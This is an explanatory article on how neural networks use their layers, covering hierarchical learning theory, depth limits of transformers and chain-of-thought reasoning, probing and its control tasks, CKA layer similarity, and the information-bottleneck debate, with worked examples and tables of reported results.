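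The formula for P* can be derived by counting how often each sequence occurs at one place in the input in each class. Synonyms have the same true frequencies because they stand for the same feature. Other sequences usually have different frequencies because the rules are random. The relative size of these differences is about (m^L / mv)^(−½), where v is the number of different features at each level. With P training examples, the random error in the counts is about (P / (n_c·m·v))^(−½). The differences become visible once the error is no larger than they are, and setting the two equal gives P = n_c · m^L.

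If the networks solve the task this way, their hidden layers should treat synonyms as equivalent. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this by swapping every sequence at one level for a random synonym and measuring how much a layer's activations changed. They divided the average squared change by the average squared distance between the activations for two unrelated inputs. A ratio of 1 means the swap changes the activations as much as a new input would, and 0 means it changes nothing. The ratio fell towards 0 at about P* examples, together with the test error. The layers of the trained network matched the levels of the task. Swapping synonyms at the lowest level stopped affecting the activations from layer 2 onward, swapping those at the next level stopped affecting them from layer 3, and so on.

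Two further experiments show that having enough layers isn't sufficient. In one, deep networks in the "lazy" regime, where hidden layers barely change during training, needed exponentially many examples even when their architecture matched the hierarchy. In the other, Cagnetta and colleagues chose the rules so that no single sequence helped predict the class. The hierarchy was still there, but deep networks often did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. So gradient descent seems to need partial clues at the bottom of the hierarchy to find the levels above.

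### Higher layers correct lower ones

*Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) argues that training the higher layers of such a hierarchy improves the features in the lower ones, so the lower layers keep changing after the higher layers start using them.

Their example uses neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU. A few layers can then represent polynomials of degree 4, and one more layer can reach degree 8. The network has to learn

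x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Ideally, the lower layers would learn the feature x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and the next layer would use it to build the rest. But if the lower layers train alone, training fits them to the whole target. They can't represent the last term, which has degree 8, so their features become distorted to approximate part of it. For instance, they might learn (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which mixes x₃ into a feature that should depend only on x₁ and x₂. Once the higher layer trains too, it learns the degree-8 term. This removes the term from the remaining error, and the lower layers move back towards the right feature.

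Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same effect in AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. They trained only the first layer for 80 passes through the data, by which time it had stopped improving. Then they trained all the layers together for another 120 passes. Pictures of the first layer's filters show that they improved again in the second phase. The layers above may therefore affect what a trained network's first layer detects, so it is risky to explain a network one layer at a time from the bottom.

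They also proved that, in networks of squaring neurons, a variant of gradient descent can learn certain L-layer targets in time polynomial in the number of inputs, d. Methods that fix their features in advance would need a number of examples or steps that grows as d to a power proportional to 2^L. The theorem requires each layer of the target to contribute much less than the layer before it. It also requires L to grow more slowly than log log d. For a million inputs, log₂ log₂ d is only about 4, while the image classifier that motivates the work has 110 layers.

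### Dependent steps in a transformer

In a transformer, the number of layers limits how many steps can run in sequence, each building on the last, within a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to logits). At each layer, a position can read what earlier positions computed up to the layer below. A longer text therefore lets the network do more work in parallel, but it doesn't raise the limit on sequential steps.

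Researchers often test what extra layers can compute with a task similar to following cups in a shell game. The model receives a list of n rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60 called A₅, and has to give their combined result. The order of the rearrangements matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough. Working out where a dial ends up after a series of turns is much easier, because the model only has to add the turns.

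Complexity theorists describe the limit in terms of circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed and their number of gates grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Each gate can read any number of inputs and computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it stores numbers with about log n digits of precision, where n is the length of the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual kind of proof, which replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and joins these circuits together, so that a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth.

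Most theorists believe the A₅ task lies outside TC⁰, but this is a conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta list as open the even more basic question of whether TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time.

The limit also concerns inputs that grow without bound. For a given length, a modest number of layers is enough. A network can combine the first rearrangement with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at once. Each round halves the list, so about log₂ n rounds reduce n rearrangements to one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is 29 layers for 64 rearrangements and 77 for 262,144.

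They then trained transformers on 100 million A₅ sequences and recorded the longest prefix that each model could handle with at least 95% accuracy. For models of 6 to 24 layers, the best runs fitted

layers = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

By this fit, six layers can follow about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Adding width helped much less. Increasing the vector at each position from 128 numbers to 1,024 raised the six-layer model's fitted length only from about 9 to about 30. In this case, training found a solution about as efficient as the theory allows.

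*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, in which models with 2, 4 and 8 layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements. The four-layer models followed more rearrangements than Merrill and Sabharwal's six-layer models, so this limit depends on more than the number of layers.

#### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model that writes out its reasoning can get past the limit, because each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. In the A₅ task, it can write down the combined result after each rearrangement, and then no pass has to do more than one step. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much different amounts of writing add:

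| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more; a later proof shows that it is still only TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Any process with a fixed set of states, including the A₅ task |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume idealised attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling the stream. They also describe the best possible weights, which training may not find.

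In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers that wrote down every intermediate result solved the A₅ task perfectly at all lengths up to 128. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the written results, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Extra tokens without useful content let the network do more in parallel, but they don't carry a result from one pass to the next.

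Two of their other results show how far training can fall short of what a model could compute. Four-layer models can follow about 30 rearrangements in one pass, so they should easily be able to combine a few between written results. But models trained to write down only every k-th result did no better than chance. The second result involved a different set of rearrangements, for which a circuit of fixed depth is known to exist. Without written steps, models reached only 25% accuracy on long inputs because training didn't find that circuit.

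### Real images and language

Evidence from real data is much less direct. Cagnetta and colleagues applied their formula to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, they estimated that a network would need about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is similar to what modern networks need. But they chose those assumptions because they seemed reasonable, and the estimated range is wide enough that many other theories would pass the same test. Real data also break the rules of the Random Hierarchy Model, which gives each sequence only one meaning, whereas an English word can have several. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest testing whether language models become insensitive to swapped synonyms in the same way.

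Allen-Zhu and Li also used CIFAR-10 to check their assumption that each layer contributes much less than the one before. A network with two hidden layers can classify more than 75% of the images correctly, and going from seven layers to eight adds less than one percentage point. These results support the assumption, but they don't show that the network's layers correspond to levels in the images. Simon and colleagues note that theory plays little part in everyday practice, so designers don't rely much on such results.

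The theory predicts that language models need more layers for problems with more steps that depend on earlier ones. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found limited evidence of this in pretrained models working out family relationships, and clearer evidence after further training on the task.

He and colleagues tested how much four open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, rely on written reasoning. They let each model finish reasoning about a mathematics problem, replaced the reasoning with filler and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the models still got 13–33% right, and the largest model did best. The researchers interpret this remaining accuracy as the share of problems the models can solve without any serial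 computation.

That goes further than the evidence allows. They also described the A₅ task to Qwen3-32B in words, using rotations of an object. With only four rotations, the model was right 62% of the time with its reasoning and at most 3% without it. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction combines four rearrangements in at most 13 layers, and Qwen3-32B has several times as many. Even allowing for the layers needed to read the question, a shortage of layers is unlikely to be why the model failed without reasoning. It had probably learned to do such steps in writing but not in one pass. The drop on the mathematics problems could partly have the same cause.

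Another of their tests is informative whatever the cause. They kept only the first part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and compared its accuracy with how often the part they kept already stated the correct answer:

| Share of reasoning kept | Correct answer already stated | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
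| 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

The two rise together, so on these problems the final pass seems mostly to copy an answer the model has already written. To explain how the model reached it, a researcher would have to study the earlier passes that produced the reasoning, along with the text that connects them.

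## What does it show when information can be read from a layer?

The usual way to find out what a layer contains is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights can't change.
2. Run it on many inputs with known labels and record the activations h of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from h alone: probabilities = softmax(Wh + b). Only W and b change.
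4. Measure the classifier's errors on new inputs.
5. Repeat with a new classifier for every other layer.

The label can be the class the network is trained to predict or any other property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence. A linear classifier only computes weighted sums of the activations, so it succeeds only if directions in activation space separate the labels. Its loss is convex, unlike a deep network's, so training reliably finds the best weights.

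### Image classifiers

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear probes to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes from the layers of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. The early layers of such networks can have millions of activations, too many for a practical probe, so for ResNet-50 Alain and Bengio condensed each feature map to one number.

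| Where the probe reads | Numbers it receives | Error on new images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The photograph itself | 3 | 99% |
| After block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| After block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| After block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| After block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| After block 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
| After block 16 (the last) | 2,048 | 31% |

The error fell at almost every block. Some of the fall may come from the probe receiving more numbers, since at the photograph it received only one for each colour, too few for a fair test. But from block 8 to block 13 the probe always receives 1,024 numbers, and the error still drops by 26 percentage points. For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations and again found an almost perfectly steady improvement with depth. This surprised them, and they thought it needed explaining, because training requires the classes to be linearly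 separable only at the last layer.

Usable information about the photograph, meaning information that a given kind of classifier can extract, increases in the later layers. The total information can't increase, because each layer computes its activations only from those of earlier layers. In the exclusive-or network, for example, the hidden layer contains less information than the input, yet a linear probe would fail on the input and always be right on the hidden layer.

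A probe's error can fall from layer to layer even in an untrained network. In a small network for handwritten digits, it fell from 8% to 2% across layers that still had their random starting weights. A good probe score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for an untrained network of the same design.

### When the probe learns the task itself

Probes learn, unlike the thermometers to which Alain and Bengio compared them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's success comes from its own training. They studied ELMo, an early language model with two layers that take context into account, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

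For comparison they made up a control task. A program draws a random label for every word in the vocabulary and uses it wherever the word occurs. "Love" might always count as an adjective, both in "they love music" and in "a love of music". No knowledge of English helps with these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang then define

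selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and measured it for several probes on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the larger one can memorise arbitrary labels for most words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo had computed the parts of speech. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could do well by memorising the usual one for each word.

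A probe can also be too simple, so a low score from a linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent. In a second task, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. The simplest suitable probe reached 89.0%, and one with a hidden layer reached 92.3%. After Hewitt and Liang adjusted the probes for selectivity, the probe with one hidden layer no longer did better than the simplest one (90.5% against 91.0%), but a probe with two hidden layers still did best, with 92.8%. They interpret this to mean that some information about grammar is present in a form that the simplest probe can't read.

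Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the embeddings, and that this helps the probe. So a difference in accuracy of less than a percentage point is a poor basis for deciding which layer "represents" grammar best.

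Control tasks have problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble natural language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control task accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so it depends on the model as well as the probe. It also varied between layers in Hewitt and Liang's results, where linear probes of the same design scored 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second.

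*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, and doesn't require researchers to tune the probe for selectivity. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared selectivity with another criterion on English, French and Spanish text. The two largely agreed about which probes were better, so the choice of measure may matter less than having some control.

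### Properties that the network never needed

Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the network needed the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on data where the property was useless for the task. The networks had to decide whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. From a large dataset for this task, the researchers selected the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on a random sample of equal size, in which tense did vary.

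Ravichander and colleagues then froze all the networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one architecture, the probe was right 82.8% of the time when the network was trained on only the past tense and 82.9% when it was trained on both. Guessing would give 50%. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject and the object of a sentence were singular or plural, and with three more architectures. In all 12 comparisons, the two accuracies were within 2.7 percentage points of each other.

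Much of this information came from the word embeddings the networks started with, which had been trained earlier on a different task and already contained a good deal about tense. When the same architecture started with random embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, which was still above chance and still about the same whether or not tense varied in the training data.

A network can even preserve pure noise. In an artificial version of the task, the inputs were two strings of the letters a and b, and the answer depended only on whether they began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c had no connection with the answer, yet probes could detect it well above chance. Irrelevant information in a vector doesn't raise the loss as long as later layers ignore it. Smaller networks did the task equally well but kept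 less of this noise, which suggests that the larger networks kept it partly because their representations had spare room.

These were small networks from before transformers became common. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that a probe can find a property the network doesn't use, and large models have far more capacity to represent properties that a given task doesn't need.

### Probes on current language models

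A probe shows that information is available in a stated form. A complete claim names the layer, the inputs, the kind of classifier and the baseline. For example, it could say that a linear classifier can recover tense from layer 12 with 90% accuracy on sentences like those tested, compared with 65% from the same layer of an untrained model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, limit claims in the same way for models that refuse harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer, then refusal is "decodable from this layer". It doesn't follow that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both this layer's activations and whether the model refuses.

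Linear probes remain standard, largely because they work well. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that the features of sparse autoencoders don't consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks. It adds that the success of linear probes doesn't explain why a deep nonlinear model would keep information in linear form, and proposes that the architecture is responsible.

More powerful probes don't necessarily find more information. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used probes to distinguish three kinds of failure on medical questions in two open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear method was right 51.5% of the time, against 34.6% for a random control, and probes with a hidden layer did no better. A trained linear probe used different directions in activation space but was almost as accurate, at 51.2%. So a probe's accuracy doesn't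 show that its direction is the only one that carries the information, or the one that later layers use.

Controls have become more varied. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) probed five models for how they explain people's behaviour in short scenarios, leaving out one type of scenario at a time during training and testing on it. The study ran three controls:

- **Shuffled labels.** Probes trained on these stayed near chance, so the original scores depended on a real link between activations and labels.
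- **Compressed activations.** Projecting each activation vector at random onto 64 numbers generally lowered the accuracy.
- **Words only.** A classifier saw only which words occurred in the scenario, weighted by how distinctive they were. The probes didn't beat this baseline in every model and layer.

The third control is the most demanding. If word counts predict a property as well as a layer's activations do, the probe gives no evidence that the model has worked out anything beyond the wording. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to guard against a similar problem, because a probe could learn that "walk" is a verb without any information about its role in the sentence.

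Probe accuracy also can't rank properties by how much of a representation they account for. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes of wav2vec2-base, a model of spoken language, identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. We can conclude very little from this about which property matters more, because the two tasks may not be equally hard. The paper's "encoding probe" instead predicts the activations from a list of properties. Researchers can then see how much each property contributes after accounting for the others, which also helps when properties are correlated.

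None of these controls tests whether the network uses the information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a parallel in neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of these representations predict how people categorise it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Gemma-2-9B and found that only about 12% of the features most aligned with a truth probe were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive.

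### Comparing whole layers

A probe tests for one property, which someone has to choose beforehand. To compare entire layers, within one network or between two, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. Single neurons in two networks usually don't correspond, so CKA compares the layers' representational similarity matrices, the tables of inner products between inputs. Subtracting every neuron's average activation first gives one table per layer, K and L. CKA multiplies the matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the overall size of the two tables:

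CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The formula ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖) gives the same number directly from the centred activations X and Y, which have one row per input. Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The number lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means the tables are identical apart from their overall scale.

Take the two small linear networks with the inputs P, Q and R, where the second network multiplies one hidden number by 4 and compensates for this in its output weights. After centring, and multiplying everything by 9 to avoid fractions, the tables are:

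| Pair of inputs | K (first network) | L (second network) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P and P | 5 | 20 |
| Q and Q | 8 | 68 |
| R and R | 17 | 32 |
| P and Q | 2 | −28 |
| P and R | −7 | 8 |
| Q and R | −10 | −40 |

The last three rows count twice, once for each order. CKA is 1,764 / √(684 × 10,944), or 0.64, even though the two networks give the same output for every input. Rotating the hidden vectors or doubling all of them would have left CKA at 1. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't change when the vectors are rotated or all scaled equally, but does change when single directions are stretched. They proved that a measure unaffected by every reversible linear change can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

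The main test in "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" used ten convolutional networks of the same design, trained from different random starts. For each layer in one network, each similarity measure picked the most similar layer in another. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, the best of the older measures. The paper also compared networks trained on two sets of photographs, one with 10 classes and one with 100. The early layers were similar across the two datasets and the later layers much less so. This fits the idea that early layers detect general patterns and later ones depend more on the task.

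However, high similarity doesn't prove that two layers detect the same things. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a normally trained image classifier with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between the networks' early layers was fairly high, although their filters looked completely different. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the result seems to depend on which networks are compared.

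Low similarity can also mislead. Davari and colleagues copied a late layer's activations for 10,000 images and, in the copy, moved one class further from the others. The same linear classifier still sorted more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions, but CKA quickly fell towards zero. Moving a single image far enough had the same effect, because a point far from the rest produces huge entries in CKA's table, which dominate the score. This can happen without deliberate changes too. Earlier researchers had noticed that the later layers of very large networks all looked alike by CKA, and traced the pattern to a few dominant images.

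Davari and colleagues then retrained a network to produce patterns of CKA values they had chosen between its layers, while keeping its outputs nearly the same. They could make the first and last layers look very similar, or make the chart of similarities show a Christmas tree, and accuracy stayed above 85%, compared with 85.9% originally. They say many applications may never run into such changes, but advise caution with models whose training is unknown.

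Several later results show that similar representations and similar behaviour do not always go together. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks computing the same function can have a CKA similarity arbitrarily close to zero, and *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower the CKA of otherwise identical representations. Braun and colleagues point out that networks with the same hidden vectors can also compute different functions, because their output weights can differ.

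Another way to compare layers is model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measures how well the combined network performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA values can differ considerably from stitching results and have no intuitive meaning. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports a benchmark of more than 20 similarity measures, none of which was consistently best at tracking how similarly networks behave.

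CKA is most convincing when a different method supports it. Kornblith and colleagues made an image classifier eight times as deep by repeating its layers, which lowered its accuracy. According to CKA, more than half of the deeper network's layers were very similar to the last one. They also trained a separate linear classifier on each layer, and the accuracy of these classifiers stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

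## Do deeper layers discard what the task does not need?

A network that identifies the animal in a photograph doesn't need the colour of the sky. Its later layers might keep this information, lose it, or keep it in a form that is hard to extract. A probe can't easily distinguish the last two cases, because it fails to recover the colour in both.

Starting in 2015, Naftali Tishby of the Hebrew University and colleagues argued that during training, deep networks lose details the task does not need, and that this helps explain why they do well on new examples. Their theory, the information bottleneck, relies on a quantity called mutual information.

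### Fitting, then compressing

The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to identify the value of X. The mutual information between X and a representation T is the part of this uncertainty that disappears once T is known:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

In the exclusive-or network, four equally likely inputs carry 2 bits. The hidden layer turns (0, 1) and (1, 0) into the same point, so half the time it leaves 1 bit undecided, and I(X;T) is 1.5 bits. With Y as the right answer, one can compare three possible representations:

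| Representation T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two inputs themselves | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| The hidden layer | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| The answer alone | 1 bit | 1 bit |

All three contain everything about the answer, but they differ in how much else they contain. The information bottleneck scores them by

I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

where lower is better and β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the answer is worth. With β = 2 the scores are 0, −0.5 and −1, so the answer alone is the best representation.

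In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured both quantities during training. Their networks had up to seven hidden layers, narrowing from 12 neurons to 2, and sorted 4,096 possible inputs into two classes. The neurons used tanh, a function whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To calculate the information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical.

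Training had two phases in results averaged over 50 networks. For a few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of passes that followed, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second phase compression and thought it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting. They attributed compression to the randomness of training on small batches. Once the error is low, the gradients computed from different batches mostly point in different directions, so the weights move randomly among settings that keep the error low. They argued that this random movement removes details of the input. But in networks trained on only 5% of the inputs, compression also removed information about the label.

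### A quantity that depends on the bins

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases, but when they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. It was also absent in larger ReLU networks that classified handwritten digits, where they estimated the information differently.

A single neuron can show why. Suppose its input is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and training gradually increases its weight w. The table uses 30 bins for tanh, as in the original experiment, and 100 bins between 0 and the largest activation for ReLU, as Saxe and colleagues did.

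| Weight w | tanh activations | Measured information | ReLU activations | Measured information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 | 1 bit | 0, 0, 0.01, 0.03 | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | −0.29, −0.10, 0.10, 0.29 | 2 bits | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | −1.000, −0.995, 0.995, 1.000 | 1 bit | 0, 0, 3, 9 | 1.5 bits |

In this example, the tanh neuron's measured information rises and then falls, because large weights push the activations into the two outermost bins. The measurement therefore shows compression, even though the neuron never loses information, since its four activations are different numbers in every row. The ReLU neuron does lose information, because it turns both negative inputs into zero, but its measured information never falls.

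These networks are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that the true mutual information in a tanh network therefore barely depends on what the network has learned. It is infinite if the inputs vary continuously. With finitely many inputs, it equals their entropy for almost any choice of weights, because different inputs nearly always give at least slightly different activations. In the original experiment, which had 4,096 inputs, the true value is 12 bits both before and after training, and the binned estimates approach it as the bins shrink.

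Saxe and colleagues also tested the other parts of the theory. Tanh networks compressed about as much when every training step used the whole training set, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause compression. Some networks did well on new examples without compressing, and some tanh networks compressed while overfitting. These results are strong evidence against compression as a general explanation of why deep networks work.

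The intuition behind the theory held up in a narrower form. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were noise. The network's information about the 70 noise inputs rose at first and later fell, while its total information about the input kept rising. The fall happened while the network was fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards.

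To find out what the binned measurements had been tracking, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every hidden neuron, which makes the mutual information finite and meaningful. Small amounts of noise hardly affected accuracy. On handwritten digits, the network made about 50 errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.1. In these noisy networks, information about the input fell when the activations for inputs of the same class moved so close together that the noise made them hard to tell apart. The binned estimates also measure this clustering, whether or not the network has noise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had therefore observed a real change in the geometry of the layers rather than a loss of information.

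Later studies disagree about when compression occurs. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the bins to the activations and found compression even with activation functions that don't level off like tanh, though the amount varied widely between random starts. Only compression in the last layer was correlated with better performance on new examples. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoided estimation by using networks with quantised activations, which can take only a limited number of values, and found no compression in the hidden layers with ReLU. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports compression phases for five activation functions, but it redefines the quantity being measured. The new definition may make for a better theory, but the results don't support the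 original claim.

### Usable information

Another repair is to measure how much information a particular kind of reader could extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with intercepted encrypted messages in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Mutual information counts such a message as fully informative about the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but the message is nearly worthless to anyone else until it is decrypted.

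Their definition first fixes a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. It then compares the best prediction of Y that V allows without seeing X with the best prediction after seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Each term is the lowest average value of −log₂(probability given to the right answer) that any predictor in V achieves. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. When V is limited, computation can increase this quantity. In the exclusive-or network, a linear classifier gets 0 bits about the answer from the two inputs but the full 1 bit from the hidden layer, although that layer contains less information about the input.

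This quantity is essentially a probe's score in bits. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) used it to look for compression again in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*. They trained ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 photographs only by whether their class number was odd or even, an arbitrary split of the ten classes. A network that kept only what this task needs would retain 1 bit. At regular points in training, they fitted a small neural network to the last hidden layer and measured how much information it could extract about which of the ten classes a photograph belonged to.

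Information about the ten classes beyond odd or even first rose, although the training did not require it, and then fell after about 100 passes through the data. By the end, the decoder could extract none of it. This matches the rise and fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described, here in a realistic network with ReLU and measured without bins.

But this loss of class information depended on the training settings. The information fell only when batches contained 128 images or fewer. At a low learning rate (the size of each training step), it did not fall either, yet that network still reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 96.5% and 96.8% for two networks that had lost the information. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups, the information did not visibly rise and then fall, although the network ended with little information beyond the groups. Such loss is therefore common under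 ordinary settings, but a network can be nearly as accurate without it.

Earlier training also affected what the networks kept. Kleinman and colleagues trained small networks on a simpler task that required identifying a colour to choose a direction. The last layers normally kept almost no usable information about the colour. When the researchers first trained the networks to report the colour, much of that information remained after they retrained them on the direction task.

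These results show only that the information became harder to decode. A more powerful decoder might have recovered the ten classes from tiny differences in the activations. This hardly matters for the network's own decision, because only a linear step follows the last hidden layer, and that step is weaker than the decoder used in these experiments.

### Clusters in image classifiers

Clustering is easiest to see in the last hidden layer of a classifier. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image classifier on seven standard datasets and kept going long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. Four things happened, which they named neural collapse:

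1. The activations for all training images of a class converged on the average for that class.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, became equally long and spread out as far as possible at equal angles. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1).
3. The output weights for each class came to point in the same direction as that class's average.
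4. The network's choice became equivalent to picking the class whose average is nearest.

The angle between any two classes is 120 degrees when there are three classes and about 96 degrees when there are ten, and every class is equally far from every other. A fully collapsed layer therefore retains no information about what distinguishes one cat from another, and its distances don't even show that a cat is more like a dog than a lorry. During this collapse, accuracy on new images and resistance to small deliberate changes in the images both improved.

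Complete collapse would be a true loss of information, but real training only approaches it, and a later computation with enough precision could magnify the small differences that remain. Collapse also describes the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed it there in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but found that it failed on test images. Test images keep some of their variety, so collapse alone can't explain why a network classifies them well.

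#### How the clusters form across depth

Separation into classes begins well before the last layer. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measure it by a number D that compares the spread of activations within classes with the spread between class averages, so a lower D means better-separated classes. They found that each layer reduces D by roughly the same factor ρ:

D(l) ≈ ρ^l · D(0)

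where l counts the layers. If ρ were ½, for example, ten layers would make D about a thousand times smaller. The pattern appeared in networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers with several training methods. It is an approximate regularity that they observed in trained networks, not something they derived from the training rule.

*How deep is deep enough?* (2018) had already found, with a different measure, that classes separate steadily with depth on simple image datasets. They also separated, over tens of layers, in networks that had never received class labels, so some of the separation must come from the structure of the images rather than from the task.

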